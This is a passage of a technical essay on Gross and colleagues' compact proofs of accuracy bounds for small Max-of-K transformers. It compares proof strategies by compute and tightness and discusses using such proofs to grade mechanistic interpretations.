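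We can roughly estimate how much taking absolute values loosens the bound. If the entries were independent draws from a normal distribution, the absolute values of 32 products would add up to about 4.5 times the typical size of their signed sum. The recursive version takes absolute values at two more multiplications than the version that uses the trick once, so noise should make its bound about 4.5², or 20, times as large. The actual ratio is 97 to 5.67, or about 17.

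The Frobenius norms fit the same explanation. When a matrix's size is spread evenly over 32 directions, each multiplication by random weights should give a norm about √32 times smaller than the product of the two norms. Three multiplications should therefore reduce the norm by a factor of about 181. This predicts a Frobenius norm of about 1,932/181 ≈ 11 for N, and the true value is about 12.

These calculations explain why the true error is small, but they don't prove it. Making every entry in the first three matrices positive, and rearranging each row of the last so that the largest entries are in one column and the smallest in another, would raise the true error to 97 without changing any quantity in the recursive bound. So 97 is the best possible bound from those quantities alone. A tighter bound requires information about signs and positions, and the obvious way to use it is to multiply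 the matrices.

This makes the proof much more demanding than the usual tests of an interpretation. Researchers often replace a part of a network that they think is unimportant with zeros, its average or values from other inputs, and check whether the network still performs well. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a harsher version of the same test, one that replaces the unimportant part with the worst possible values. For parts that really are noise, these values can be far larger than any the network contains.

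The noise in this network isn't entirely random. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values of similar size, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors tend to be larger where both the query token and the attended token are large. Gross and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data. When the maximum is large, the next largest token is usually further below it, so an error there matters less. An argument that assumed random noise would have underestimated the error by only about 0.5, less than a tenth of a token step.

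Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what was wrong with simply multiplying the matrices, and Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even with a vocabulary of 50,000. His concern is networks with nonlinear steps between the matrices. There the matrices no longer combine into one table that a program could compute once, and tracking every way the nonlinear steps might interact takes about as much computation as running the network on all the inputs. Gross and colleagues expect the difficulty of proving an absence of structure to be a key limit on larger proofs. The Max-of-K network can't confirm that, since its matrices can still be multiplied in full. But it does show how quickly the bounds loosen, over only three multiplications of matrices whose main components have already been removed.

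It isn't known whether a better certificate exists. Gross and colleagues say the Frobenius norm is the best bound they know on a matrix's largest singular value that a program can always verify in less time than a full SVD takes. Gross gave a similar example on AXRP. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but establishing how nearly requires comparing every pair, and doing it faster would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He was advising projects that avoid the difficulty by training the network further to shrink the noise, though the proof would then be about the new weights.

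### What the approximations cost at K = 4

The same kind of shortcut works for the direct path, whose table, EU, is the product of the embeddings and the output matrix. The subcubic proof only requires a bound on the difference between any two logits in the same row of EU. The max row-diff trick gives this bound in O(vd) steps, without computing the full 64 × 64 table.

These are the average accuracy bounds for the different combinations at K = 4:

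| Strategy | Attention scores (EQKE) | Direct path (EU) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank QK | error bounded in order vd² | multiplied out | 0.675 |
| Low-rank EU | multiplied out | error bounded in order vd | 0.633 |
| Low-rank QK and EU | error bounded in order vd² | error bounded in order vd | 0.610 |
| Quadratic QK | error bounded in order vd | multiplied out | 0.316 |
| Quadratic QK and EU | error bounded in order vd | error bounded in order vd | 0.283 |

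The rank-one approximation itself loosens the bound very little. At K = 5, the subcubic proof certifies an accuracy of 0.705 with the attention table multiplied out and 0.682 with the low-rank version. The approximation also reduces computation very little at this size. Both versions take about 2²² operations because the vocabulary is only twice the network's width, so vd² is half of v²d.

The large loss comes with the recursive bound, which lowers the accuracy bound from 0.675 to 0.316. Gross and colleagues report a loss of 30–40% from reducing the attention circuit computation to order vd. In the formula for a uniform gap, a bound of 0.675 corresponds to a gap of 7 everywhere and 0.316 to a gap of 17, a difference of 10 steps. For seed 123, the two error bounds differ by 91, or 13 steps. This agreement is about as good as one could expect, since the verifier computation bounds the error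 separately for each query token and 97 is the bound for the worst token.

A larger gap can compensate for an error in the attention scores, because tokens further below the maximum draw less attention, but it doesn't reduce an error in the direct path, which bypasses the attention head. Even with all the attention on the maximum, the maximum's logit can lead by as little as 7. If the bound on the direct path exceeds that lead, the test fails at every gap. Low-rank EU also varies more between networks than the version with EU multiplied out, with a standard deviation of 0.055 instead of 0.031 at K = 5.

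Gross and colleagues also report "SVD only" variants. For low-rank QK, this variant gives an accuracy bound of 0.284 instead of 0.675, a drop equivalent to eleven token steps. The looser SVD bound should account for only two or three of those steps, so the variant probably also leaves out the mean+diff trick. At K = 5, omitting that trick lowers the subcubic bound from 0.705 to 0.405, and the SVD-only variant of low-rank QK gives 0.335, about two steps lower.

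For low-rank EU, the SVD-only variant gives a vacuous bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are almost certainly sequences of four equal tokens, of which there are 64, one for each token. The algorithm tests them separately, using the direct path's actual values instead of the error bound, and attention cannot affect them because every position holds the same token. The count matches the 57 tokens, from about 7 to 63, that an average network copies reliably. The spread between networks also fits, since the bound's standard deviation is about one sequence and the point where reliable copying begins varies by 1.2 tokens. At K = 5, the same calculation gives about 52 of the 64 sequences, which is plausible because small maxima are rarer in longer training sequences, so the network has fewer chances to learn them.

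In nearly every network, the verifier computation rejected every group of sequences with two or more distinct tokens because the bound on the direct path was too large.

### Why the OV circuit stays uncompressed

Every strategy multiplies out EVOU, the OV circuit's table for tokens, so each still has a term of order v²d. This includes "quadratic QK and EU", whose name describes only how the proof handles the attention scores and the direct path.

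A rank-one approximation cannot work for the copying table, because copying requires each row to peak in a different column. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so a row's largest entry must be where the list has its maximum or, for negative multiples, its minimum. Such a table could copy at most two different tokens. The rows of attention scores, by contrast, should be nearly identical, because larger tokens should attract more attention whatever the query token is.

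A higher-rank approximation doesn't obviously help either. All 64 tokens pass through a 32-dimensional space, so EVOU has rank at most 32. A perfect copying table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, would have rank 64. The network still copies most tokens correctly, presumably by arranging them so that they interfere little with one another. Gross and colleagues link the failure to shorten this part of the proof to a lack of understanding of how the network copies tokens through so few dimensions.

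The max row-diff trick is also unsuitable for EVOU. It can show that the entries in a row are close together, which is useful for an error term, but the proof for EVOU has to show that the entry in the correct column is well above the rest.

Geometry gives an idea of what a shorter proof would need. Each entry of EVOU is a dot product:

$$\text{EVOU}[t,i]=x_t\cdot y_i$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that the head writes when it attends to token t, and $y_i$ is the vector that the output matrix uses to compute the logit for answer i. The network copies t correctly if, among the 64 points $y_0,\dots,y_{63}$, the point $y_t$ lies furthest in the direction $x_t$. For every token t that the network copies, $y_t$ must therefore be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Checking directly that the network copies every token means comparing 64 points in 64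 directions, each with 32 coordinates, which is the v²d computation again.

Gross and colleagues think a shorter proof needs a more sophisticated algorithm for checking convex hulls. In his seminar talk, Gross listed "Convex Hull on OV" as work in progress, with a target complexity of order v²K² + vd² and no bound yet. He and his colleagues still describe the analysis as in progress in their later write-up.

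## The cost and the bound of all the strategies compared

Gross and colleagues ran all 102 strategies on all 151 networks with K = 4, producing 15,402 proofs, each with an accuracy bound and a number of operations. Two of the strategies are brute force and the cubic proof. The other 100 are variants of the subcubic proof, which treats all tokens at least a certain gap below the maximum as one case.

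### How three choices make 100 variants

All 100 variants count sequences with the same algorithm. Gross and colleagues ran every combination of ten ways to bound the error in the attention scores, five ways to bound the direct path, and two ways to combine these parts with the OV circuit (with or without the mean+diff trick).

| Part | Order of cost | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | v²d | 2: multiply out EQKE and use it whole, or split off a rank-one part and compute the error exactly |
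| Attention scores | vd² | 5: the largest singular value, or the max row-diff trick on either of two decompositions, with or without removing the average row |
| Attention scores | vd | 3: the recursive max row-diff trick, removing averages nowhere, on the query side only, or at every step |
| Direct path | v²d | 2: multiply out EU and take one worst case per query token, or one for the whole table |
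| Direct path | vd | 3: the max row-diff trick alone, or after removing an average row or a similar summary from an SVD |

Using a single worst case for the whole direct path never gives a tighter bound than using a separate worst case for each query token. Gross and colleagues included the single worst case only for comparison, and the 20 of the 100 variants that use it could at best match another variant's bound.

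The published tables group the variants into families by the order of their computational complexity. For statistics on individual networks, the paper uses the "per-model best", the variant with the highest bound for each network. This is legitimate because every variant gives a valid lower bound, and the proof only has to contain the computation for the chosen variant.

Picking the best variant for each network seems to raise the averages only slightly. Gross and colleagues report an average of 0.661 for the max row-diff trick on the attention scores, compared with 0.675 for the low-rank QK family as a whole. For low-rank EU, the corresponding averages are 0.632 and 0.633.

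### Cost and bound at K = 4

The number of operations depends only on the shapes of the matrices, so a given variant takes the same number on every network, and only its bound varies. The published operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Family | Variants | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1 | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 1 | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | 8 | 2^21 | about 0.70 |
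| Low-rank QK | 20 | 2^22 | 0.675 |
| Low-rank EU | 12 | 2^21 | 0.633 |
| Low-rank QK and EU | 30 | 2^22 | 0.610 |
| Quadratic QK | 12 | 2^21 | 0.316 |
| Quadratic QK and EU | 18 | 2^21 | 0.283 |

Dividing by the true accuracy to get normalized bounds would change these figures by less than 0.001.

A proof is on the Pareto frontier if no other proof matches it on both compute and tightness and beats it on at least one. By the rounded figures, only brute force, the cubic proof and the subcubic proof with mean+diff are on the frontier. The subcubic proof needs no more compute than any family below it in the table and gives a tighter bound. Leaving out the mean+diff trick loosens the bound without reducing the compute at this rounding.

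Gross and colleagues describe a clear trade-off in which more compact proofs have looser bounds. The trade-off holds from brute force to cubic and from cubic to subcubic. It hardly applies among the subcubic families, which require amounts of computation within about a factor of two of each other but have bounds from 0.28 to 0.70. Choices within a family can affect the bound as much as the choice of family. For example, the bound drops to 0.284 for the SVD-only version of low-rank QK.

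Nearly all of these proofs still certify far more sequences than running the network would with the same computation. In its talk, Topos Institute compares the frontier with a baseline that runs the network on as many inputs as the computation allows and counts all the others as wrong, so its bound grows linearly with computation. By the hand count of 67,584 operations per sequence, 2^21 operations are enough for 31 of the 16.8 million sequences. The subcubic proof certifies about 11.7 million with the same number of operations. The exceptions are the SVD-only versions of low-rank EU and of low-rank QK and EU, which certify about 57 sequences each. With the same computation, the baseline would certify about 31 and 62 sequences, respectively.

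### Why low-rank QK costs more

Low-rank QK replaces a step of order v²d with steps of order vd², but it takes about 2^22 operations, compared with 2^21 for the subcubic proof. Two features of the published procedure probably explain the higher count.

First, some low-rank variants try every way of grouping the four factors of the error term into two matrices, and keep the best bound. This takes 262,144 multiplications even if the program reuses intermediate results, more than the 229,376 needed to multiply out the whole attention table.

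The other is the SVD. Gross and colleagues count the work of checking each SVD, which means confirming that its two bases are orthonormal and that the pieces multiply back to the original matrix. By hand count, this adds 524,288 multiplications for the four factors. Some of this may be avoidable, because the error bound is valid for any way of splitting the matrices. Only the variants that use the largest singular value as a bound need the SVD to be correct.

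If x is the vocabulary size divided by the width d, the low-rank version takes (8x + 8)d³ multiplications for the grouping and the checks together, and the full product takes (x² + x + 1)d³. The low-rank version needs fewer when x is above 7.9. The networks here have x = 2. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, x would be 50 and the low-rank version would need about a sixth as many multiplications as the full product.

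### What the rounding hides

Two operation counts that round to the same power of two can differ by almost a factor of two, which is enough to change which strategies are on the frontier. Low-rank EU is a likely example. It replaces the multiplication of EU, which takes 2^18 operations, with a few thousand operations. It should therefore take about an eighth fewer operations than the matching subcubic variant, and before rounding it would also be on the frontier, though with a bound 7 points lower.

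The results for other sizes support this. At K = 5, the rounded operation count is 2^21 for low-rank EU and 2^22 for the subcubic proof, so both are on the frontier. At K = 10, quadratic QK is on the frontier for the same reason, with a bound of 0.392 for 2^22 operations, compared with 0.674 for 2^23.

The paper's main plot of cost against bound also suggests that the frontier has more than three points. The caption of a second plot indicates that the main one leaves out strategies that are not on the frontier, and the main plot's legend still includes low-rank and quadratic families. (The frontier there may be one for each family, in which case this is weaker evidence.)

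None of these variants greatly reduces the compute needed at the low-compute end of the frontier, because they all still multiply out EVOU, which takes about 2^18.8 operations. That step alone limits any saving over the subcubic proof to a factor of about four or five.

### What each step saves and loses

Going from brute force to the cubic proof reduces the number of operations by a factor of 2^22, about four million, and lowers the bound by 4.6 percentage points. Going from the cubic to the subcubic proof reduces the number of operations by a factor of only 2^4, or 16, and lowers the bound by about 25 points. Each halving of the number of operations therefore lowers the bound by about 0.2 points in the first step and about 6 in the second. Because of rounding, the factor of 16 could be between 8 and 32, which puts the loss per halving in the second step between 5 and 8 points.

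The contrast is smaller when measured by the share of sequences left uncertified. That share grows from 0.08% to 4.7% to about 30%, a factor of 59 in the first step and 6 in the second. Each halving of the computation multiplies the uncertified share by about 1.2 in the first step and by 1.6 in the second. The second step still loses more tightness for the computation it saves, but not thirty times more. Which measure is better depends on the use. For someone who needs to know that a network fails on fewer than 1% of inputs, the cubic bound is already too loose, so the loss in the second step is irrelevant.

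The rates also depend on which version of the paper one reads. Gross and colleagues posted fourteen versions between June and December 2024, and an earlier set of figures is still in circulation:

| Family | Earlier operations | Earlier bound | Later operations | Later bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^40 | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9845 | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 0.832 | 2^21 | about 0.70 |
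| Low-rank QK | 2^22 | 0.797 | 2^22 | 0.675 |
| Low-rank EU | 2^21 | 0.662 | 2^21 | 0.633 |

The earlier compute figure for brute force matches the hand count exactly, so the unexplained factor of 128 came in with a revision. The bound for brute force is the same in both sets of figures, but every other bound is higher in the earlier set. The same three proofs are on the rounded frontier in both sets. In the earlier set, the first step along it reduces compute by a factor of 2^15 and lowers the bound by 1.5 points, while the second reduces compute by a factor of 2^4 and lowers the bound by 15 points. In both sets, the second step lowers the bound far more relative to the compute it saves.

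The later text seems to retain at least one number from the earlier set. It lists a low-rank QK bound of 0.784 for seed 123, alongside an average of 0.661 with a standard deviation of 0.035. The bound for seed 123 is about 3.5 standard deviations above that average, but close to the earlier average of 0.797.

### Longer inputs and a larger vocabulary

Gross and colleagues trained 604 further networks, 151 for each of four settings (K = 5, 10 and 20 with 64 tokens, and K = 10 with 128 tokens), and applied the same strategies to them. They had developed the strategies by studying one network with K = 4, so this also tested whether the strategies work on other networks.

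| | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 10, v = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.9992 | 0.9990* | 0.9988* | 0.995* | 0.9972* |
| Brute force, operations | 2^47 | 2^54* | 2^86* | 2^148* | 2^96* |
| Cubic, operations | 2^25 | 2^26 | 2^28 | 2^29 | 2^31 |
| Cubic, bound | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| Subcubic, operations | 2^21 | 2^22 | 2^23 | 2^24 | 2^24 |
| Subcubic, bound | about 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.561 | 0.622 |
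| Low-rank QK, bound | 0.675 | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.547 | 0.594 |
| Low-rank EU, bound | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.538 | 0.607 |
| Quadratic QK, bound | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.392 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| Quadratic QK and EU, bound | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.321 | 0.384 |

The asterisks mark estimates. Brute force is infeasible on these larger input spaces, so Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often than they occur and corrects for this in the average. The lower bounds don't depend on these estimates. The bound of 0.884 at K = 20 is proven, as is the one at K = 4, but its distance from the true accuracy is only an estimate.

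The cubic proof scales well with K. From K = 4 to K = 20, its bound drops by 7 points and the computation it needs grows sixteenfold, while the computation for brute force grows by a factor of 2^101. The cubic bounds for K = 5, 10 and 20 took less than two minutes to compute.

The subcubic bound falls much less as K grows than it would with a constant gap. With a uniform gap g, the certified share is about ((65 − g)/64)^K, so a gap of 7 gives 67% at K = 4 but only 14% at K = 20. The actual bound at K = 20 is 56.1%, which corresponds to a gap of about 3, so the gaps must shrink as the inputs get longer.

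The training data may be the reason. With four random numbers from 0 to 63, the largest exceeds the second largest by about 13 on average; with twenty, the average gap is about 3. A network trained on longer sequences gets many more examples in which the two largest numbers are close, and it has to separate neighbouring tokens more sharply to answer them correctly. That would also explain why the quadratic QK bound rises from 0.316 at K = 4 to 0.392 at K = 10.

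Using less compute for the attention scores also loosens the bound by a smaller amount on longer inputs. The low-rank QK bound is 2.3 points below the subcubic bound at K = 5 and 1.4 points below it at K = 20. The mean+diff trick matters less on longer inputs too. Removing it lowers the subcubic bound by 30 points at K = 5, 13.5 at K = 10 and 7.5 at K = 20.

The two steps along the frontier change as follows:

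| Networks | Brute force to cubic | Cubic to subcubic |
|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 2^22 for 4.6 points | 2^4 for 25 points |
| K = 5 | 2^28 for 5.8 points | 2^4 for 24 points |
| K = 10 | 2^58 for 8.5 points | 2^5 for 24 points |
| K = 20 | 2^119 for 11 points | 2^5 for 32 points |
| K = 10, v = 128 | 2^65 for 11.5 points | 2^7 for 26 points |

Longer inputs increase the computation that the cubic proof saves over brute force, but they do little for the subcubic proof. A larger vocabulary helps the subcubic proof because it avoids one factor of v. Doubling the vocabulary at K = 10 raises the saving from 2^5 to 2^7, while the loss grows by only 2 points. One factor of v should only double the saving, so the rest of the increase is presumably rounding. At a vocabulary of several thousand, the cubic proof would need a lot of computation and the subcubic step might be worthwhile, but nobody has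 trained a Max-of-K network of that size.

At v = 128, spending more computation on the direct path unexpectedly gave a looser bound. Quadratic QK, which multiplies out the direct path, gives a bound of 0.350, while quadratic QK and EU, which does not, gives 0.384. Both treat the attention scores in the same way. The options for the direct path are not refinements of one another, and some that need less computation remove an average that those that need more leave in, which may be the cause.

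### Better proofs that nobody has run

Topos Institute rightly calls the frontier "empirical", because it consists of the best proofs among those that one team wrote down. At K = 4, a proof that isn't among the 102 would remove brute force from the frontier.

Such a proof would run the cubic computation and then check each of the roughly 787,000 uncounted sequences. At about 600 operations per sequence with the multiplied-out tables, this would take about 2^29 operations and give the exact accuracy. That is fewer operations than brute force by a factor of 2^18 using the published count, or 2^11 using the hand count.

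With this proof on the frontier, going from an exact answer to the cubic bound reduces computation by a factor of 2^4 and loosens the bound by 4.6 points. At K = 4, the large saving in the first step arises mostly because brute force runs the network wastefully. At K = 20, the combination is useless because the cubic proof leaves 12% of the 64^20 sequences uncounted, so the saving over brute force there is not just the result of a wasteful baseline.

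The cubic and subcubic proofs both count sequences separately for each maximum, so a proof can fall between them in cost and tightness by using the cubic method for some maxima and the subcubic method for the rest. The four largest maxima, 60 to 63, account for 23% of all sequences but only about 18% of the cubic proof's work. A mixed proof that uses the cubic method for only these four would take about 2^23 operations and give an accuracy bound of roughly 75%.

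The subcubic bound probably has a lot of room to improve. For seed 123, Gross and colleagues looked at the smallest gaps at which the network actually answers every remaining sequence correctly. These gaps are mostly between 1 and 5, and they exclude only about 6.9% of sequences, so a proof that could verify them would certify about 93%. Most of the drop from 100% to 70% therefore comes from loose estimates in the verifier computation, which force it to use larger gaps than necessary.

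Gross and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of this but haven't programmed it. For each pair of a maximum and a smaller token, the proof would store the worst effect that attending to the smaller token can have on the logits. It would also store how much more attention each token receives than the one below it. It would then sort the query tokens by how strongly they favour large tokens and work out how many of them it can safely include for each maximum. Most of the tables have on the order of v² entries, so the aim is a tighter bound in subcubic time.

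### What the operation count leaves out

The comparison counts only the computation needed to check a proof, not to find it. The subcubic proof comes with a table of gaps, one for each combination of maximum, query token and number of free tokens, and the verifier only has to test the entries. Finding good gaps requires a separate search. Gross and colleagues say the naive search takes longer than brute force, though they expect it would be easy to speed up. So at K = 4, someone starting with only a trained network and searching naively would use more computation to get the 70% bound than to compute the exact accuracy.

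The usual convention for proofs is to count the computation needed to check a proof but not the search that found it. This makes sense if many people will check a result that one person finds, but less sense for a developer who wants to know once how accurate a network is. A plot of total computation, including the search, would look different, and nobody has published one.

The count also leaves out the general argument. Gross and colleagues justify this by saying that even the list of a network's weights is much longer than any reasonable general argument. These networks have only 8,320 weights, and the argument for the subcubic proof is many pages long, so a fully formal version might well be longer than the list. Leaving it out is still safe here, because even the shortest record of a computation has about two million steps.

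All of these networks do the same task, and the proofs that need the least compute depend on it. They can use the gap because larger tokens attract more attention whatever the query token is. In a task where the query token decides which other token matters, such as looking up the value stored under a key, no single ordering of the tokens would let a proof treat all the "small" ones as one case, and the attention table would not be close to rank one. The cubic proof has a better chance of working for such a task, because its convexity argument doesn't need a single ordering.

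## What a proof's cost and bound say about understanding of the model

Gross and colleagues conclude from their comparison of proofs that a shorter proof requires more understanding of how the network works, and that studying such a proof also provides some understanding. They also argue that, among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the network give tighter bounds. If they are right, proofs could be used to grade work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights how it computes its answers. Gross told AXRP that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a search for a way to grade this work.

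### Counting what a proof leaves open

Comparing a proof's length with understanding requires a measure of understanding. Gross and colleagues use unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour in full, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. A proof that builds in more structure needs fewer numbers from the weights.

A proof's unexplained dimensionality is the total number of free parameters in the parts of the network it treats as black boxes. A black box could be any function with the right kinds of input and output. For example, one that takes any of 64 tokens and returns two real numbers has 2 × 64 = 128 free parameters. The proof treats the rest of the network as white boxes, which are steps whose form it specifies, such as adding up the paths through the network.

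The paper describes this as the logarithm of the number of possible functions. This works only when numbers have limited precision, because there are as many real numbers as there are lists of 128 real numbers. With 32-bit numbers, each free parameter adds 32 bits, so counting parameters gives the same ranking.

Brute force treats the whole network as one black box, which returns 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences:

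$$64^4 \times 64 = 2^{30}$$

The cubic proof specifies how the five tables combine and leaves only their entries open. EQKE, EVOU and EU have 64 × 64 entries each, while EQKP and PVOU have 4 × 64 each:

$$3 \times 64^2 + 2 \times 4 \times 64 = 12{,}800$$

The paper rounds this to 2^14.

| Family | Operations | Unexplained dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 |
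| Subcubic | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank EU | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank QK | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic QK | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic QK and EU | 2^21 | 2^13 |

Gross and colleagues call the correlation between the two columns suggestive. Nearly all of it comes from the difference between brute force and the cubic proof. Among the subcubic families there is no clear relation. For example, the low-rank QK proof leaves half as many numbers unexplained as the plain subcubic proof but takes twice as many operations.

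A hand count suggests why the measure separates these families so little. They all keep the 4,096 entries of EVOU, which already makes 2^12. Proofs that also keep EQKE reach 2^13, and a rank-one approximation needs only about 128 numbers in its place. The measure therefore registers little besides that one choice. It can also move the wrong way. Adding the low-rank treatment of the direct path to low-rank QK raises the reported figure from 2^12 to 2^13, even though the proof now assumes more about the network. (Rounding could make a small rise look like a doubling.)

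The correlation is also partly built in, because a verifier has to read or compute each free number at least once, so a proof can't take fewer operations than its unexplained dimensionality. A stricter test would measure understanding without referring to the proof, and the paper doesn't include one.

The cubic proof leaves 12,800 numbers unexplained, more than the network's 8,320 weights. Listing the weights would describe the network more briefly, but checking accuracy from that list means running the network on every input. Gross said on AXRP that a short proof compresses the record of all those runs, but not necessarily the network itself. Similarly, a one-line loop in a computer program may take a million steps to run.

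### What the proofs require and what they give

The cubic proof requires very little understanding of the model. According to Gross, the only insight it needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, with everything else treated as an error term. The proof is valid even without this insight, because its convexity argument holds for any weights. An untrained network would have an equally valid cubic proof of the same length, but the bound would be near zero. The insight gives a reason to expect a good bound, so a proof's length is evidence of understanding only when the bound is also good.

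Low-rank QK is the first proof strategy that uses anything like a mechanism, namely that larger tokens attract more attention. Gross and colleagues say the insights used before it mostly have the form "the model varies more along this axis than this other axis". They also know that attention scores rise almost linearly with token size, but no proof relies on the linearity, so they wouldn't expect an automated search for short proofs to discover it.

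On the AXRP podcast, Gross made the strong claim that the search for reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete". The 102 strategies can't establish this, because people who had already reverse-engineered one of the networks designed all of them, and there is no comparison with attempts to shorten the proof without that knowledge. The best evidence is that the team got stuck on the copying table, EVOU, whose mechanism they don't understand. This is what we would expect if the claim were true, but one example can't rule out that the table is simply hard to check.

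Gross and colleagues suggest trying many proof strategies on a network and seeing which gives the tightest bound. For example, replacing every row of EU with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path must depend little on the query token. If subtracting an average from the query embeddings tightens the lower-compute bound on the direct path, the query tokens share a component that the output matrix doesn't filter out well. If subtracting averages still helps bound the attention error after the leading singular components are removed, the remainders still share some structure.

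These findings about the weights are real but small, and at least the first is visible as vertical bands in an ordinary heatmap of EU. According to the paper's conclusion, the proofs did not lead to "qualitatively novel insights". So in this experiment, the proofs relied on existing understanding of the model much more than they added to it.

### Faithfulness at a fixed length

Gross and colleagues tested whether faithfulness tightens the bound independently of proof length, using the proofs that replace EQKE with a rank-one approximation. Each proof variant takes the same number of operations on every network, but the networks differ in how close their attention tables are to rank one. The ratio of the first singular value to the second measures this closeness and averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

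The clearest trend is for the proofs that bound the attention error by its largest singular value. The best-fitting line at K = 4 is

$$\text{normalized bound} = 0.44 + 0.00020 \times \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two singular values. Its R², the share of the variation in the bound that the line accounts for, is 0.41. The slope is positive at the other sizes too:

| Networks | Slope | Intercept | R² |
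|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 0.00020 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| K = 5 | 0.00015 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| K = 10 | 0.000074 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| K = 20 | 0.000098 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| K = 10, v = 128 | 0.000085 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

With 151 networks at each size, the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. At K = 4, a ratio one standard deviation higher goes with a bound 2.6 points higher, and individual networks scatter around the line by about 3 points. For example, the network from seed 123 has a ratio just under 500, about one standard deviation below average, but its bound for low-rank QK and EU is 0.635, above the average of 0.601.

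Some trend of this kind has to appear because the ratio enters the calculation directly. For a rank-one approximation, the verifier's limit on the attention error is √2 times σ₂. For a network with the average ratio, that limit is 2.5 token steps, where a step is about 7. Raising the ratio by one standard deviation lowers the limit by about half a step. By the formula for a uniform gap, each step changes the accuracy bound by about 4 points at this level, so the bound should rise by roughly 2 points. The fitted line gives 2.6. The same formula implies that further increases in the ratio raise the bound by less and less, which fits the paper's remark that the trend at other sizes is clearest on the early points.

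The regression therefore supports only the claim that the same computation certifies a tighter bound for networks that better fit one interpretation, that attention is rank one. More than half of the variation in tightness comes from other sources, which may include the copying table and the direct path. The regression also compares different networks under this single interpretation, but someone grading interpretations wants to compare several of them on the same network.

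The mean+diff trick comes closer to that comparison. Suppose we need an upper limit on f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. Let f be about 10 when y = 1 and about 0 when y = 2, and let g be about −10 when y = 1 and about 0 when y = 2, with x and z having little effect. The sum is never much above 0, but adding the separate maxima of f and g gives a limit of about 10. Someone who knows that f barely depends on x can first average f over x for each y, subtract that average from f and add it to g. Both maxima are then close to 0, and so is their sum.

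With this trick, the subcubic proof certifies an average of 0.702 at K = 4, compared with 0.349 without it, and both versions take 2^21 operations after rounding. Knowing which quantities vary along which axis thus doubles the bound on the same networks. Proofs are attractive as tests of an interpretation because a mistaken belief about the network can loosen the bound without making it false. Here, the bound holds however strongly f depends on x, though a stronger dependence makes it looser.

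### Why more understanding goes with looser bounds

The relation reverses when all the strategies are considered together. Brute force uses no understanding and gives the exact accuracy. The cubic proof uses one fact and certifies 95%, and the proofs that use the most facts certify 70% or less. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of several groups reverses in the pooled data.

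More understanding goes with tighter bounds within a family of proofs but looser bounds across families, and proof length explains the reversal. The strategies that use the most understanding also use the least computation. At a fixed length, understanding tightens the bound, but having less computation loosens it by more. "Understanding" also means different things in the two comparisons. Within a family it means how well a rank-one table fits the network, and across families it means how many facts the proof uses, so the two can be related to the bound in opposite ways without contradiction.

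The paper's explanation is that understanding is a form of compression. Unless a network can be compressed without loss, a more compressed account of it must leave out more, however good the account is. The same appendix also suggests that the weak bounds reveal gaps in understanding, and predicts that the bounds will improve as interpretability matures, which would make the loss temporary.

For these networks, compressing the explanation of the model seems to loosen the bound only a little. Most of the lost tightness comes from the crude estimates the verifier uses to show, with little computation, that the parts it ignores are harmless.

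### Using a proof to grade an interpretation

One existing way to test an interpretation is causal scrubbing, which randomizes whatever the interpretation treats as unimportant and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Gross pointed out on AXRP that the whole network would pass this test perfectly if offered as an explanation of itself. Penalizing an explanation for having many parts doesn't solve this, because one part could contain the entire computation. Penalizing the length of the description doesn't solve it either, because if a network finds the maximum perfectly, "it computes the maximum" is a very short description that doesn't explain how. A proof about the network has to connect the description to the weights, and the proof's length includes the steps that do this.

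Gross wanted a way to grade interpretations that even a powerful optimizer couldn't cheat, partly because AI systems may come to write them. He gave the example of OpenAI's early work in which one language model labelled the neurons of another. It is hard to know how much to trust such labels, whereas anyone can check a proof.

The meaning of a bad grade is less clear. The interpretation may be wrong, it may be right but hard to turn into a proof, or the network may have no short explanation.

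A correct interpretation can yield a low accuracy bound. Low-rank QK certifies 0.675 and quadratic QK certifies 0.316, though both rely on the same account of attention in the same networks. They differ in how much computation they use to bound the error. Gross would reply that the account is incomplete, since it doesn't explain why the small errors don't accumulate. He separates the question of how a network could do a task from the question of how this particular network does it. He compared the second question to explaining how a person grows, which would also require showing that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill them. He added that when he got stuck shortening a proof for another small network that does modular addition, he kept finding something he had only thought he understood.

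Filan, the host, said that neuroscientists don't seem to work to that standard. Gross conceded that they may not need to if they only want to know how a brain could do such a thing at all.

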